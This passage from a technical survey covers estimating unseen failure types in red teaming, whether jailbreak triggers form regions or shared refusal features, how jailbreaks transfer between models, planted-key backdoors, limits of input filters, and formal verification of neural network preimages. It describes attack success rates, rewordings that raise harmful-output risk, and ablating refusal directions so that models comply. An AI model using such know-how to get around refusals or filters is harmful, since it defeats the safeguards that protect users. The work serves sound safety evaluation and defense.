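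If a red team has found 400 failures and 12 types have appeared exactly once, an estimated 12/400, or 3 percent, of further failures will be of a new type. This doesn't mean the team has found 97 percent of all types, because the missing 3 percent could be one type with a probability of 3 percent or 300 types with a probability of 0.01 percent each.

The estimate is also uncertain. Its standard error is approximately

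√(s(1 − s/n) + 2d) / n,

where d is the number of types that have appeared exactly twice. If d is 8, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, and an approximate 95 percent interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6 percent.

The 3 percent is a share of failures, not of prompts. If the 400 failures came from 100,000 randomly sampled user prompts, about 12 in 100,000 further prompts should cause a type of failure not seen in the sample. A service that receives a million similar prompts a day would see about 120 of these failures daily. A list of harm categories could not provide this estimate, because the estimate depends on how often each type of failure occurs.

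### From rain forests to software releases

Ecologists use the same estimate when they sample insects in a rain forest and want to know how likely the next one is to belong to an unseen species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to find bugs in other software. Each input corresponds to an insect, and its species can be the path the input takes through the tested software or the memory error it causes.

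This approach can work even if the fuzzer has found no bugs. Suppose a tester classifies every input by its behavior, and any vulnerability would appear as a new type of behavior. The probability that the next input exposes a vulnerability is then at most the probability that it produces a new type. If 20 types have appeared exactly once among ten million inputs, the probability of a new type is about 2×10⁻⁶. Böhme also describes how to estimate how much longer the fuzzer must run to lower this bound to a target such as 10⁻⁸.

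Böhme tested these ideas by running AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. AFL doesn't draw inputs independently, because it favors variations on inputs that have produced something new. The estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew.

A red team could similarly classify all of a model's answers, including the harmless ones, which would give a bound even if it observed no failures. But software can record a program's path exactly, because the path is a fixed sequence of instructions, whereas an answer in ordinary language has no comparable label. If the categories are broad, a harmful answer might fall into an existing harmless category, and the bound would not hold.

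Böhme's probabilities also describe what a fuzzer will find rather than what users will encounter. A bug that the fuzzer reaches once in a billion inputs could be on the sign-in screen. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore applies s/n to reports from people testing software before its release. If each report is a random draw from what users encounter, s/n estimates the chance that the next user will encounter a bug that no tester has.

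Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas justify the estimate by imagining a reservoir of infinitely many types, each so rare that it never appears twice. They assume that every type seen once comes from this reservoir, which makes s/n the most likely size of the reservoir. Some of those types are ordinary bugs that happened to appear only once, so the assumption tends to overstate the missing mass. They describe s/n as a conservative upper bound for deciding whether to release software.

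The bound holds only on average, however. Their simulation has 20 equally common bugs:

| Draws | Average s/n | Average missing mass | Samples where s/n was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 50 draws, s/n underestimated the true missing mass in 43 percent of samples. A developer has only one sample, so s/n offers little protection against an underestimate.

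The 89 percent for 100 draws is less reassuring than it looks. In about 89 percent of these samples, all 20 bugs had appeared, so the missing mass was zero and any estimate would have been high enough. In the rest, at least one bug was missing, so the missing mass was at least 5 percent. For s/n to reach 5 percent, at least five bugs would have to appear exactly once, but on average fewer than one did. The supposed upper bound therefore failed in almost every sample that had missed a bug.

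Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that s/n is noisy and point to statistical inequalities that add a safety margin. A release decision should use the upper end of the resulting interval, which in the earlier example is 5.6 percent instead of 3 percent. The estimate still gives a trivial display error the same weight as a crash. For a language model, it wouldn't distinguish between a rude reply and instructions for a weapon as the next new type of failure.

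### Why red teaming breaks the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, but a red team usually learns from its attempts. Suppose the team with 400 failures and 12 types seen only once finds a reliable attack and produces 1,600 more failures with it. The estimate falls from 3 percent to at most 0.6 percent, although the team has learned nothing about the remaining types.

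A search that seeks novelty has the opposite effect. MAP-Elites keeps only the best prompt in each cell, so if each of 60 successful cells counts as a type, every type appears exactly once and s/n is 100 percent, however thorough the search was. Public bug lists have the same problem, according to Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, because they usually record each bug once no matter how many users encountered it.

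Böhme's results with AFL suggest that some adaptation is tolerable, but they come from very long runs on ordinary programs. For a language model, a safer procedure is to stop training the attacker, draw many independent attacks from it, and record every failure, including repeats. The target model must also stay fixed, because the old counts no longer apply once a developer trains it to resist the failures.

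Even with independent draws, the estimate depends on how researchers group failures into types. For the same 400 failures, s/n is zero if they all fall into six broad classes with many examples each, but 100 percent if every differently worded prompt counts as its own type. Researchers should decide how to group failures before the search and report the estimate at more than one level of detail.

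Labeling mistakes have a large effect because s is usually small. If a judge wrongly gives four of 400 failures a unique label, those four make up a third of the 12 types seen once. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label each attack three times and kept the labels that at least two runs agreed on. In their checks, about 11 percent of the sub-technique labels from a single run were wrong. The basic estimate also assigns each failure to one type, but many attacks combine several techniques. Böhme describes a separate statistical model for inputs that belong to several types.

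The hardest problem is that real attackers sample differently from the tester. A failure type that makes up one in 100,000 of the tester's failures will probably not appear in a sample of 400, and it adds almost nothing to the tester's missing mass. If attackers learn about it and share it, it could account for half of the failures they find. The 3 percent estimate may therefore be correct for the tester but useless for predicting what those attackers will find.

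The choice of attacker can determine whether red teaming finds any failures to count. On the agents that He and colleagues tested, their own system succeeded in 52.4 percent of attempts in one setup, while three other automated attackers succeeded in at most 0.7 percent. The comparison was uneven because the other attackers worked with fixed user requests, while He and colleagues' system could also write the harmless request that led the agent to the hidden text. But a developer who had used only the other three would have found almost no failures from which to estimate what they had missed.

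OpenAI's results show a similar gap. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained on GPT-Red's attacks, fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, where the attacker writes to the model as a user. For indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues kept some scenarios and strong attacks out of training, and GPT-5.6 failed on about 11 to 50 percent of these. The two tests use different kinds of attacks and some of the scoring is noisy, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar attacks alone. Still, the 0.05 percent rate clearly can't be applied to attacks from other sources.

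Attacks sampled from a different group of attackers can test coverage directly. If 50 of 1,000 successful human attacks are of types that the automated red team never found, the red team's missing mass for that group of attackers is about 5 percent. In one comparison with human attackers, GPT-Red broke 84 percent of the scenarios and people broke 13 percent. But those rates don't show whether the human attacks included types that GPT-Red had missed, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider.

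## Testing whether triggering inputs form regular patterns

A coverage grid groups failures by description, but inputs with similar descriptions may not behave alike. That depends on the structure of the triggering set, for which there are four rival pictures. Triggers could be isolated points, each a separate accident surrounded by harmless inputs. They could form connected regions, in which small changes lead from one trigger to another. They could look unrelated as text but act on the same few features inside the model. Or they could all contain an arbitrary key that someone planted. Each picture predicts different results when a tester varies a known trigger:

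| Picture | Rewording the trigger | Moving in small steps to another trigger | Trying it on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated points | Usually fails | Fails along the way | Works only by chance |
| Connected regions | Usually works | Works along some path | Works if the models have similar regions |
| Shared features | Works if the feature still responds | May fail for text but work for activations | Works if the models have similar features |
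| Planted key | Works only if the key survives | Works if every step keeps the key | Fails unless that model has the same key |

A real triggering set can contain a mixture of all four.

Research on image classifiers first suggested that triggering inputs are scattered, and later that they fill broad regions. Szegedy and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that changes too small to see could make a classifier mislabel an image. They suggested that such images lie in rare pockets scattered among ordinary ones. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the errors fill broad regions instead, because an image pushed far enough in one well-chosen direction stays misclassified over a wide range of distances. Tramèr and colleagues estimated in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) that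 these regions extend in about 25 independent directions, many of which different models share. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports that, for a language model that accepts images, only 12 of 21 points on a straight path between successful attack images also worked as attacks, while all 21 points on a curved path did.

Because text changes one token at a time, any claim that text triggers form a region depends on which texts count as close together.

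### A map of failures in three models

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines closeness between prompts by two scores, each between 0 and 1. The first measures how indirect the request is, from a plain question to a metaphor or hypothetical. The second measures how much authority the prompt claims, from none to that of an administrator or expert. Dividing each score into 25 intervals gives a grid of 625 cells.

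MAP-Elites, a search that fills a grid with prompts, ran on each model for up to 15,000 queries and kept the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. Two judge models rated the answers for ten kinds of harm, and a prompt's score was its highest rating in any category. A cell counted as failing if its prompt scored above 0.5.

| Model | Cells reached | Failing cells | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
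| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 (93.9%) | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 (64.3%) | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 |

Llama's failing cells form one nearly unbroken area, while GPT-OSS-20B's are mixed with passing ones. Munshi and colleagues conclude that failures occupy extended regions rather than isolated points.

The map is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because each cell shows only the worst prompt found there. On Llama, 15,000 queries over 394 cells average about 38 per cell. If 7 percent of prompts failed and the failures were scattered at random, a cell with 38 prompts would contain at least one failure 94 percent of the time, so the map would look almost solid even though the failures had no pattern. To rule this out, a researcher could report the share of failing prompts in each cell and check whether neighboring cells have more similar shares than they would if the scores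 were shuffled.

Unreached cells can't be assumed safe. The search never reached 398 of the 625 cells on GPT-OSS-20B. PAIR, an attack method that repeatedly refines a prompt, reached 395 cells on the same model with the same budget, but only 73 of them failed. The share of reached cells that failed was 64.3 percent with the first search and 18.5 percent with PAIR, so it depends on the search as well as the model.

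The finding that no cells failed on GPT-5-Mini depends on the cut-off. Its highest score was exactly 0.50, and a cell fails only above 0.5. All four search methods tried on it had the same highest score, which suggests that this maximum may come partly from how the judges' ratings are combined. In a much smaller run with a cut-off of 0.30, seven of the 14 cells reached on GPT-5-Mini failed.

### Smoothness depends on the description

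Munshi and colleagues describe the maps as continuous surfaces but acknowledge that prompts are discrete. The continuity comes from the two scores, which another language model assigns. Prompts in the same cell may share no words, and adding a few words that claim authority could move a prompt across the grid. Different axes would produce a different surface from the same prompts and answers.

The scorer may even create some of the structure. Llama's map has narrow bands of lower harm at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, which Munshi and colleagues interpret as thresholds for recognizing authority. But if the scorer mostly gives scores in multiples of 0.05, hardly any prompts will land in the steps from 0.36 to 0.40, 0.56 to 0.60 and 0.76 to 0.80. The search would then have few chances to find a strong prompt there, and the map would show bands close to the observed ones regardless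 of how the target model behaved.

Even on these axes, the surface can be rough. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) made a similar map for GPT-3.5 Turbo in *The Defense Trilemma* and measured a steepest slope of 23.63. One grid step is 0.04, so the score changed by about 0.95 between two neighboring cells, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Whether an input filter can remove a region

Munshi and colleagues also argue that no continuous input filter can remove the regions they found. An input filter rewrites a prompt before the model receives it, and it is continuous if similar prompts get similar rewrites.

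The argument rests on a theorem by Bhatt and colleagues. Let f(x) be the harm score of prompt x, τ the cut-off below which a prompt is safe, and D(x) the filter's rewrite of x. The theorem assumes that f and D are continuous, that D leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and that the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece). If the space contains both safe and unsafe prompts, some prompt z with f(z) = τ has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The filter leaves those safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves z unchanged. It therefore can't bring every prompt below the cut-off.

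This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, that f(x) = x and that the cut-off τ is 0.5. A filter that replaces every x above 0.5 with 1 − x is continuous, leaves the safe numbers unchanged and makes every unsafe number safe, so only 0.5 remains at the cut-off.

For a whole region to survive, the harm score must rise faster than the filter can lower it. Bhatt and colleagues prove that a prompt x stays above the cut-off after filtering if

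f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1) · d(x, z),

where d is distance, K is the most that the filter stretches distances, and ℓ is the fastest that the score changes along the filter's moves. In the number example, K and ℓ are both 1, so the score would have to rise with a slope above 2. Its slope is 1, and no region survives.

Munshi and colleagues tried three filters on Llama-3-8B: one that screens out improbable text, one that paraphrases prompts and one that rewrites them according to written principles. They report no violations of a related lower bound on the score after filtering,

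f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L · K · d(x, safe prompts),

where L is the steepest slope of the score. But their own estimates are 6.75 for L and between 13 and 23 for K. One grid step away from the safe prompts, the bound is already between about −3 and −6. Scores can't go below zero, so the test had almost no chance of finding a violation.

Of the failing cells, 76.5 percent still failed with the first filter, 70.0 percent with the paraphraser and 27.3 percent with the rewriter. But with the rewriter, the search reached only about 117 cells instead of 394. At least 253 of the roughly 269 cells that no longer counted as failing were never reached, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rewriter made them safe.

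The theorem's assumptions also fit real prompts poorly. Token strings of limited length form a finite set of separate points, which isn't connected. Bhatt and colleagues respond that a continuous surface can pass through any finite set of scores. This is true even of random scores, so it doesn't show that the model behaves smoothly.

For finite sets, Bhatt and colleagues prove only that a filter that makes every prompt safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same text. A filter that replaces every unsafe prompt with one harmless question does this, and a developer may be happy with it. They also make clear that the theorem doesn't cover filters that refuse prompts, checks on the model's output, or further training.

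### Ordinary rewording

The rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues, described earlier, tested much smaller differences between prompts. Across 309 harmful requests, the worst of Grok-3's 25 rewordings was often several orders of magnitude riskier than the original. For one request about spreading hostility toward foreigners, the estimated risk rose from 9.3×10⁻⁷ to 0.19 on Phi-4 and from 2.0×10⁻⁴ to 0.45 on Qwen2.5-7B.

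Plain sampling gives a more reliable comparison, because the smallest estimates are unreliable. On a subset of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each original request and 100 to its worst rewording. The first two columns of percentages show the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer. The last column shows the share expected if each rewording were as independent of the others as a new request and had the same chance of failing as an original.

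| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings | Expected if rewordings were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% | 99% |

The increase from the first column to the second shows that rewording matters a lot. But the second column is well below the third, so rewordings of the same request seem to have more similar effects than unrelated requests do. This suggests some regularity by topic, although the estimates may not always reflect the worst rewording, and some rewordings may have slightly changed the request's meaning.

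The experiment also started from the original requests, most of which rarely triggered the behavior. It shows that a harmless prompt often has a harmful rewording, but it doesn't measure how many rewordings of a harmful prompt are also harmful. To tell whether harmful prompts are isolated points or form connected regions, researchers would need to reword the worst versions again and measure how many of the new versions still trigger the behavior.

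### Why the two results can both be right

Similar prompts seem to fail together on the map, but they can differ a hundred-thousandfold in the rewording experiment, which defines similarity differently. Twenty-five rewordings of a blunt request are probably about equally direct and claim no authority, so they would land in one cell or a few neighboring ones. If only one were harmful, MAP-Elites would keep it and discard the other 24. This could happen in every cell of an area, and the map would look smooth there even if almost every prompt in the area were harmless.

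The two studies also differ in that Munshi and colleagues record how harmful a judge considers an answer, while Angell and colleagues estimate how often harmful answers occur. A prompt that produces a very harmful answer once in 1,000 tries could receive the top score in the first study if that answer happened to come up, but a probability of 0.001 in the second.

The results therefore don't conflict, since together they fit a triggering set that spans many styles of request but has an irregular boundary at the level of wording. A filter that blocks only known prompts would miss many rewordings, while one that blocks whole cells of the map would also block many harmless prompts.

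### Transfer between models

A trigger that depends on the quirks of one model's weights should rarely work on another model. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this on 20 open-weight models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model.

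To compare two models, the researchers ran 10,000 harmless prompts through both and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbors in each model's activations. They measured the models' similarity as the number of neighbor pairs found in both models, divided by the number found in either. They then checked how well a jailbreak's average harm score on one model predicted whether it would work on the other.

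Jailbreaks always transferred strongly between very similar models. Between less similar models, transfer varied and was sometimes also strong. When the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, the two became more similar and jailbreaks transferred better between them. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves.

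These results favor shared regions or features over isolated accidents, at least for published jailbreaks. But the 33 strategies are a biased sample of the triggering set, because people tend to publish strategies that work on several models. Some strategies may also transfer because they exploit an ability that only some models have, such as reading encoded text.

### The behavioral geometry of models

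In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compare models using only their answers. They sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers, converted each answer into an embedding and measured how far apart the models' answers were. This places each model on a map where nearby models give similar answers. To predict a new model's attack success rate, they average the rates of its five nearest neighbors.

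The best predictions combined this map with a direct count of the new model's failures. With 50 prompts, the combined method identified the most susceptible quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.25. Adding the map to the count helped most when there were very few prompts. It reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by about five percentage points with five prompts, but by only 0.3 points with 50.

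Mapping the models with harmless prompts was about as useful as mapping them with a typical category of harmful prompts. Attack categories with similar wording also produced similar maps (correlation 0.649). A model's failures therefore seem to depend partly on a general tendency that affects many categories, which would be surprising if the triggers were all unrelated.

But the map shows similarities between models rather than between prompts. Two models that each fail on 10 percent of attacks could sit close together on it, even if one fails on a compact group of prompts and the other on prompts scattered everywhere. We can therefore infer little about the shape of a model's triggering set from how often it fails.

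The same model weights can behave very differently under different system prompts. When Helm and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B with 100 system prompts, its attack success rate ranged from 22 to 80 percent. A study of whether triggering inputs form regular patterns should therefore keep the system prompt fixed or treat it as part of the input.

### Internal directions that control refusal

Examining the model's activations tests the third picture more directly. As in the activation steering described earlier, researchers find a direction in activation space by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on requests it should refuse. According to *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing one such direction made models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

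If refusal depended only on this direction, the triggering set would have a short description. Let h(x) be the activation for a harmful request x, r the refusal direction and c a threshold. The model would comply whenever

h(x) · r < c.

This condition divides activation space with one flat boundary, so the prompts that make the model comply form a regular set there. The same prompts could still look unrelated as text. One might be a role play, another an encoded message, and another a rewording with one unusual verb.

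Later work found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified several in Gemma 2 2B that each affect refusal and barely influence one another, though the later ones had weaker effects. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. In the model they show in detail, the directions were typically 53 to 66 degrees apart.

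Despite these angles, adding any of the 11 directions increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests similarly. At the strengths in the main results, most refusal rates were close to 100 percent, which left little room for differences. By contrast, removing a single direction turned between 0 and 74 percent of refusals into compliance, depending on the model and the direction. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds did so for 70 to 87 percent. Joad and colleagues then broke the directions into smaller features and found a core that many kinds of refusal share, plus features specific to one topic or style.

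This supports the third picture, with several features rather than one. However, these experiments change the activations directly, so they show that the features can control refusal but not that ordinary jailbreaks work through them. *Minionese* summarizes some evidence that ordinary jailbreaks do. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the activations still represented the request as harmful even though the model no longer refused.

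The experiments by Joad and colleagues cover three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may be organized differently. The experiments also cover only behaviors that refusal normally prevents. A model may flatter users or write insecure code without ever coming close to refusing, and a planted key could set off a behavior without affecting the refusal features.

### Why a one-to-one mapping does not make the set small

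*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, for a standard transformer with random starting weights and a finite number of ordinary training steps, the probability that any two different prompts share the same final activation is zero.

The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, which is an especially strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof rules out the first case by giving one setting of the weights that makes the distance nonzero. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of being in the zero-volume set, and training steps don't move them into it. There are finitely many pairs of prompts up to a given length, so the result holds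 for all of them at once.

The theorem doesn't account for rounding on real computers, and someone could build an exception by giving two tokens the same embedding. But Nikolaou and colleagues also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same internal state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the proof extends from internal states to the model's full output probabilities.

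The theorem is compatible with a harmful behavior having many triggers. It shows that each exact internal state comes from a single prompt, but a harmful behavior covers an enormous number of states. Similarly, doubling a whole number is a one-to-one operation, yet one whole number in five gives a result that ends in zero. Many different results end in zero, just as many different answers receive the same verdict from a judge.

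The same counting argument applies to prompts. There are about 3×10¹⁴⁰ inputs of 30 tokens and two possible verdicts, so at least 1.5×10¹⁴⁰ inputs must share a verdict. The theorem doesn't determine which verdict that is. It also doesn't require triggers to have similar activations, because a one-to-one mapping can place two triggers far apart and a harmless prompt next to one of them. The theorem is therefore compatible with all four pictures of the triggering set.

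### Patterns among the triggers that searches find

Known triggers also tend to look more regular than the full set. Many searches build on earlier successes and near misses, so they find triggers with other triggers or near misses nearby. Suppose half of a triggering set lies in regions where one rewording in five also works, and the other half is isolated points. A search that rewords each success 25 times would get about five more triggers from each one in a region and none from an isolated point. After a few rounds, nearly all of its triggers would come from the regions, and the whole set would look connected.

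A planted key is the extreme case. Rewording, small steps and transfer can reveal the key only if the tester already has an input that contains it.

Independent draws from a fixed input distribution avoid this bias, because an isolated trigger is as likely to be drawn as an equally probable one in a region of triggers. Wu and Hilton's reference runs, with 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, provide such samples for small models. Researchers could change one token at a time in the triggers from those runs and count how many of the changed inputs still trigger the behavior. This would measure how connected the set is without favoring the triggers that are easiest to find, though the result would apply only to random tokens and one-token behaviors.

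## Proving which inputs in a bounded region trigger the behavior

Testing can miss triggers that lie between the sampled inputs, however many are sampled. If a network takes numerical inputs, formal verification can rule out missed triggers in a region that has exact limits. Some methods also describe the set of triggers within that region, using the under- and over-approximations introduced in the first section.

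### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network, an input region and an output property. The verifier checks whether any input in the region makes the network produce an output with that property. To check for a harmful behavior, a researcher specifies that behavior as the output property. A "no" proves that the region contains no triggers, and a "yes" comes with an example of one.

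A standard benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter and scores five possible advisories, with the lowest score being the best. One test is whether "clear of conflict" ever gets the highest (worst) score within a region of inputs where the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Marzari and colleagues report that it does in 34 of the 45 networks.

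Marzari and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and others that answering such queries is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, as a proposed trigger is here by running the network once. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast method for all verification queries would also solve many scheduling and logic problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

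The difficulty comes from the network's neurons. Most of the networks in this research use ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we knew which ReLUs were on, the network would be a linear function and the query would be easy. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2×10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off.

Counting the triggers is #P-complete, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Marzari and colleagues prove this using Katz's construction, which turns a logical formula into a network. Each way of making the formula true corresponds to exactly one trigger, so a fast way to count triggers would also be a fast way to count the solutions of any such formula, and nobody knows one.

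Both results describe the worst case. A query may be easy if the region is so small that nearly every ReLU stays on or stays off throughout it. In practice, the running time can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs that switch within the region, so a verifier may reach its time limit without an answer.

### A network solved by hand

Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and a single ReLU:

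f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.25.

Suppose the output is harmful when f is positive. The input to the ReLU, z = x₁ + x₂ − 1, ranges from −1 to 1. f is positive exactly when z > 0.25, which means x₁ + x₂ > 1.25. The triggers form a right triangle in one corner of the square, with legs of length 0.75, so they fill 0.75²/2 = 28.125 percent of it.

For a large network, nobody can read off the triggering set like this. Verifiers therefore use linear relaxation, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

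αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. With α = 1/2, the lower line is z/2.

The upper line implies that f can be positive only if (z + 1)/2 > 0.25, which means z > −0.5. The region where this holds is an over-approximation that covers 87.5 percent of the square, and the other 12.5 percent is provably harmless. The lower line implies that f must be positive if z/2 > 0.25, which means z > 0.5. The region where this holds is an under-approximation that covers 12.5 percent of the square. In a deeper network, the program works back from the output layer by layer until it has two linear functions of the inputs, one that bounds the network's output from below and one that bounds it from above.

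A better slope α can improve the lower line. With α = 1, the line is z itself and the under-approximation is exactly the true triangle, while with α = 0 the under-approximation is empty. The upper line has no adjustable slope, so improving the over-approximation requires a smaller range for z.

Branch-and-bound gets smaller ranges by splitting the region and bounding each part separately. If we split on the sign of z, the ReLU is off in one part, where f is always −0.25, and on in the other, where f is z − 0.25. Both parts are now linear, so the bounds give exactly 28.125 percent. Cutting the square in half at x₁ = 0.5 reduces the over-approximation only from 87.5 to 68.0 percent, because the ReLU still switches in both halves. With many ReLUs, every split can double the number of parts, which causes the exponential growth.

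### Bounding the triggers from outside

Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, compute over-approximations with a method called INVPROP. Earlier fast verifiers derived the range of each neuron from the input region alone. INVPROP also uses the output property, because only inputs that satisfy it can be triggers. In the hand-worked network, this gives the exact answer without any splitting:

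1. The upper line shows that every trigger has z > −0.5, so l can rise from −1 to −0.5.
2. The upper line for the new range is (z + 0.5)/1.5. It exceeds 0.25 only if z > −0.125.
3. With l = −0.125, the same calculation gives z > 0.156.
4. The ReLU is now on for every possible trigger, so f = z − 0.25 and every trigger has z > 0.25.

The over-approximation shrinks from 87.5 to 61.7, 35.6 and finally 28.125 percent of the square.

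Real networks seldom give such exact results, because each neuron's range depends on many others. INVPROP also describes the set by limits in chosen directions, such as "no trigger has x₁ + x₂ below 1.25". Together, these limits always form a convex shape, with no holes or dents. Kotha and colleagues show how loosely such a shape can fit, using a two-input classifier trained to accept points from two separate clusters and flag all others as unfamiliar. With 40 directions and no splitting, INVPROP's over-approximation of the accepted points was 4.39 times as large as the true set. Even exact limits in those directions gave a shape 1.47 times as large, after 26 minutes of computation. Splitting the input square into quadrants reduced INVPROP's ratio to 1.14 in 12 seconds.

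Kotha and colleagues' main example is a controller for a simple vehicle whose state is a position and a velocity. They looked for every state from which the vehicle would be inside an obstacle ten steps later. INVPROP took 18 seconds and returned a region 1.46 times as large as the true set. The best earlier method they could run took 43 seconds and returned a region about 4,000 times as large as the true set. For a drone with six state variables, INVPROP took 214 seconds and the earlier method took 662. They report that INVPROP's region was 257 times smaller, although the volumes in their table imply a factor of about 2,600.

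### Approximating the set from both sides

An over-approximation doesn't prove that any input is harmful. PREMAP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, can either over-approximate or under-approximate the set. Each approximation is a union of non-overlapping polytopes (shapes with flat sides).

The output property must be a list of linear inequalities that all hold at once. In the parking example from the first section, the network picks lot 1 if that lot scores at least as high as each of the other three, which makes three inequalities. PREMAP computes a linear lower bound on each score difference. Wherever all three bounds are at least zero, the network provably picks lot 1. Upper bounds give the over-approximation in the same way.

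The program then uses random samples to estimate which part of the region has the largest gap between the polytope and the true set. It splits that part, adjusts the slopes α to narrow the gap, and repeats. It can stop at any time with a valid approximation.

For the results below, the program stopped when an under-approximation covered 90 percent of the true set, or an over-approximation was at most 110 percent of the true set's size. The last three tasks used targets of 75 and 125 percent.

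| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Polytopes inside | Time, inside | Time, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2 | 20 | 4 | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| Aircraft advisories | 4 | 21 | 15 | 10.8 s | 1.0 s |
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 128 | 66 | 31 s | 11 s |
| Moon landing | 8 | 128 | 97 | 76 s | 72 s |
| Formation flight | 8 | 512 | 677 | 590 s | 42 s |

An exact method took 53 minutes on the parking task and 106 minutes on the aircraft task, and could not handle the larger networks. Zhang and colleagues also compared PREMAP with a later version of INVPROP that computes both over- and under-approximations. On the parking task, INVPROP's over-approximation was slightly tighter and faster to compute than PREMAP's. On a smaller region of the formation-flight task, INVPROP's under-approximation covered 44 percent of the set in six minutes, while PREMAP's covered 76 percent in 13 seconds.

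PREMAP can also handle images, by splitting on the signs of neurons instead of cutting the input region. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a digit classifier with 784 input pixels and 600 hidden neurons, approximating the safe set, which is the altered images that the network still classifies correctly. A proven under-approximation of the safe set contains no misclassified images, so the rest of the region contains every trigger and possibly some safe images.

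When every pixel could change by up to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, PREMAP covered the whole safe set, as estimated from samples, with two polytopes in about three seconds. At 0.09, it needed 563 polytopes and six minutes to cover 75 percent. When only the pixels in a central patch could change, but to any value, PREMAP covered the whole safe set for a 3×3 patch. For a 4×4 patch, it covered 43 percent in about nine minutes.

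The containment is proved, but these coverage figures are estimated from samples. In one comparison, with pixel changes of up to 0.04, α,β-CROWN, a verifier that has won the field's annual competition, could not determine whether the classifier was always right. In three seconds, PREMAP returned two polytopes that covered an estimated 100 percent of the region, but that estimate doesn't prove the classifier is always right either. If 10,000 random images all fall inside the polytopes, up to 0.03 percent of the region could still lie outside them, at 95 percent confidence, and an attacker needs only one misclassified image there.

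### The faster 2025 version

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREMAP2. The original version picked neurons that would divide the samples evenly, while PREMAP2 favors neurons whose straight-line bounds are loosest. This was its most useful change. PREMAP2 also draws new samples when the parts of the input region become small, and skips demanding calculations for parts that appear to need no more work based on the samples.

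The tests used 32×32-pixel color photographs of traffic signs. A patch of 3×3 to 6×6 pixels could take any colors, so between 27 and 108 color values could vary. The table shows how often each method covered 90 percent of the safe set within ten minutes. ProbSpec is a competing method that splits only the inputs. The convolutional network, a type designed for images, has 28,800 activations in its first layer alone.

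| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| ProbSpec | 29% | 13% |
| PREMAP | 50% | 36% |
| PREMAP2 | 85% | 70% |

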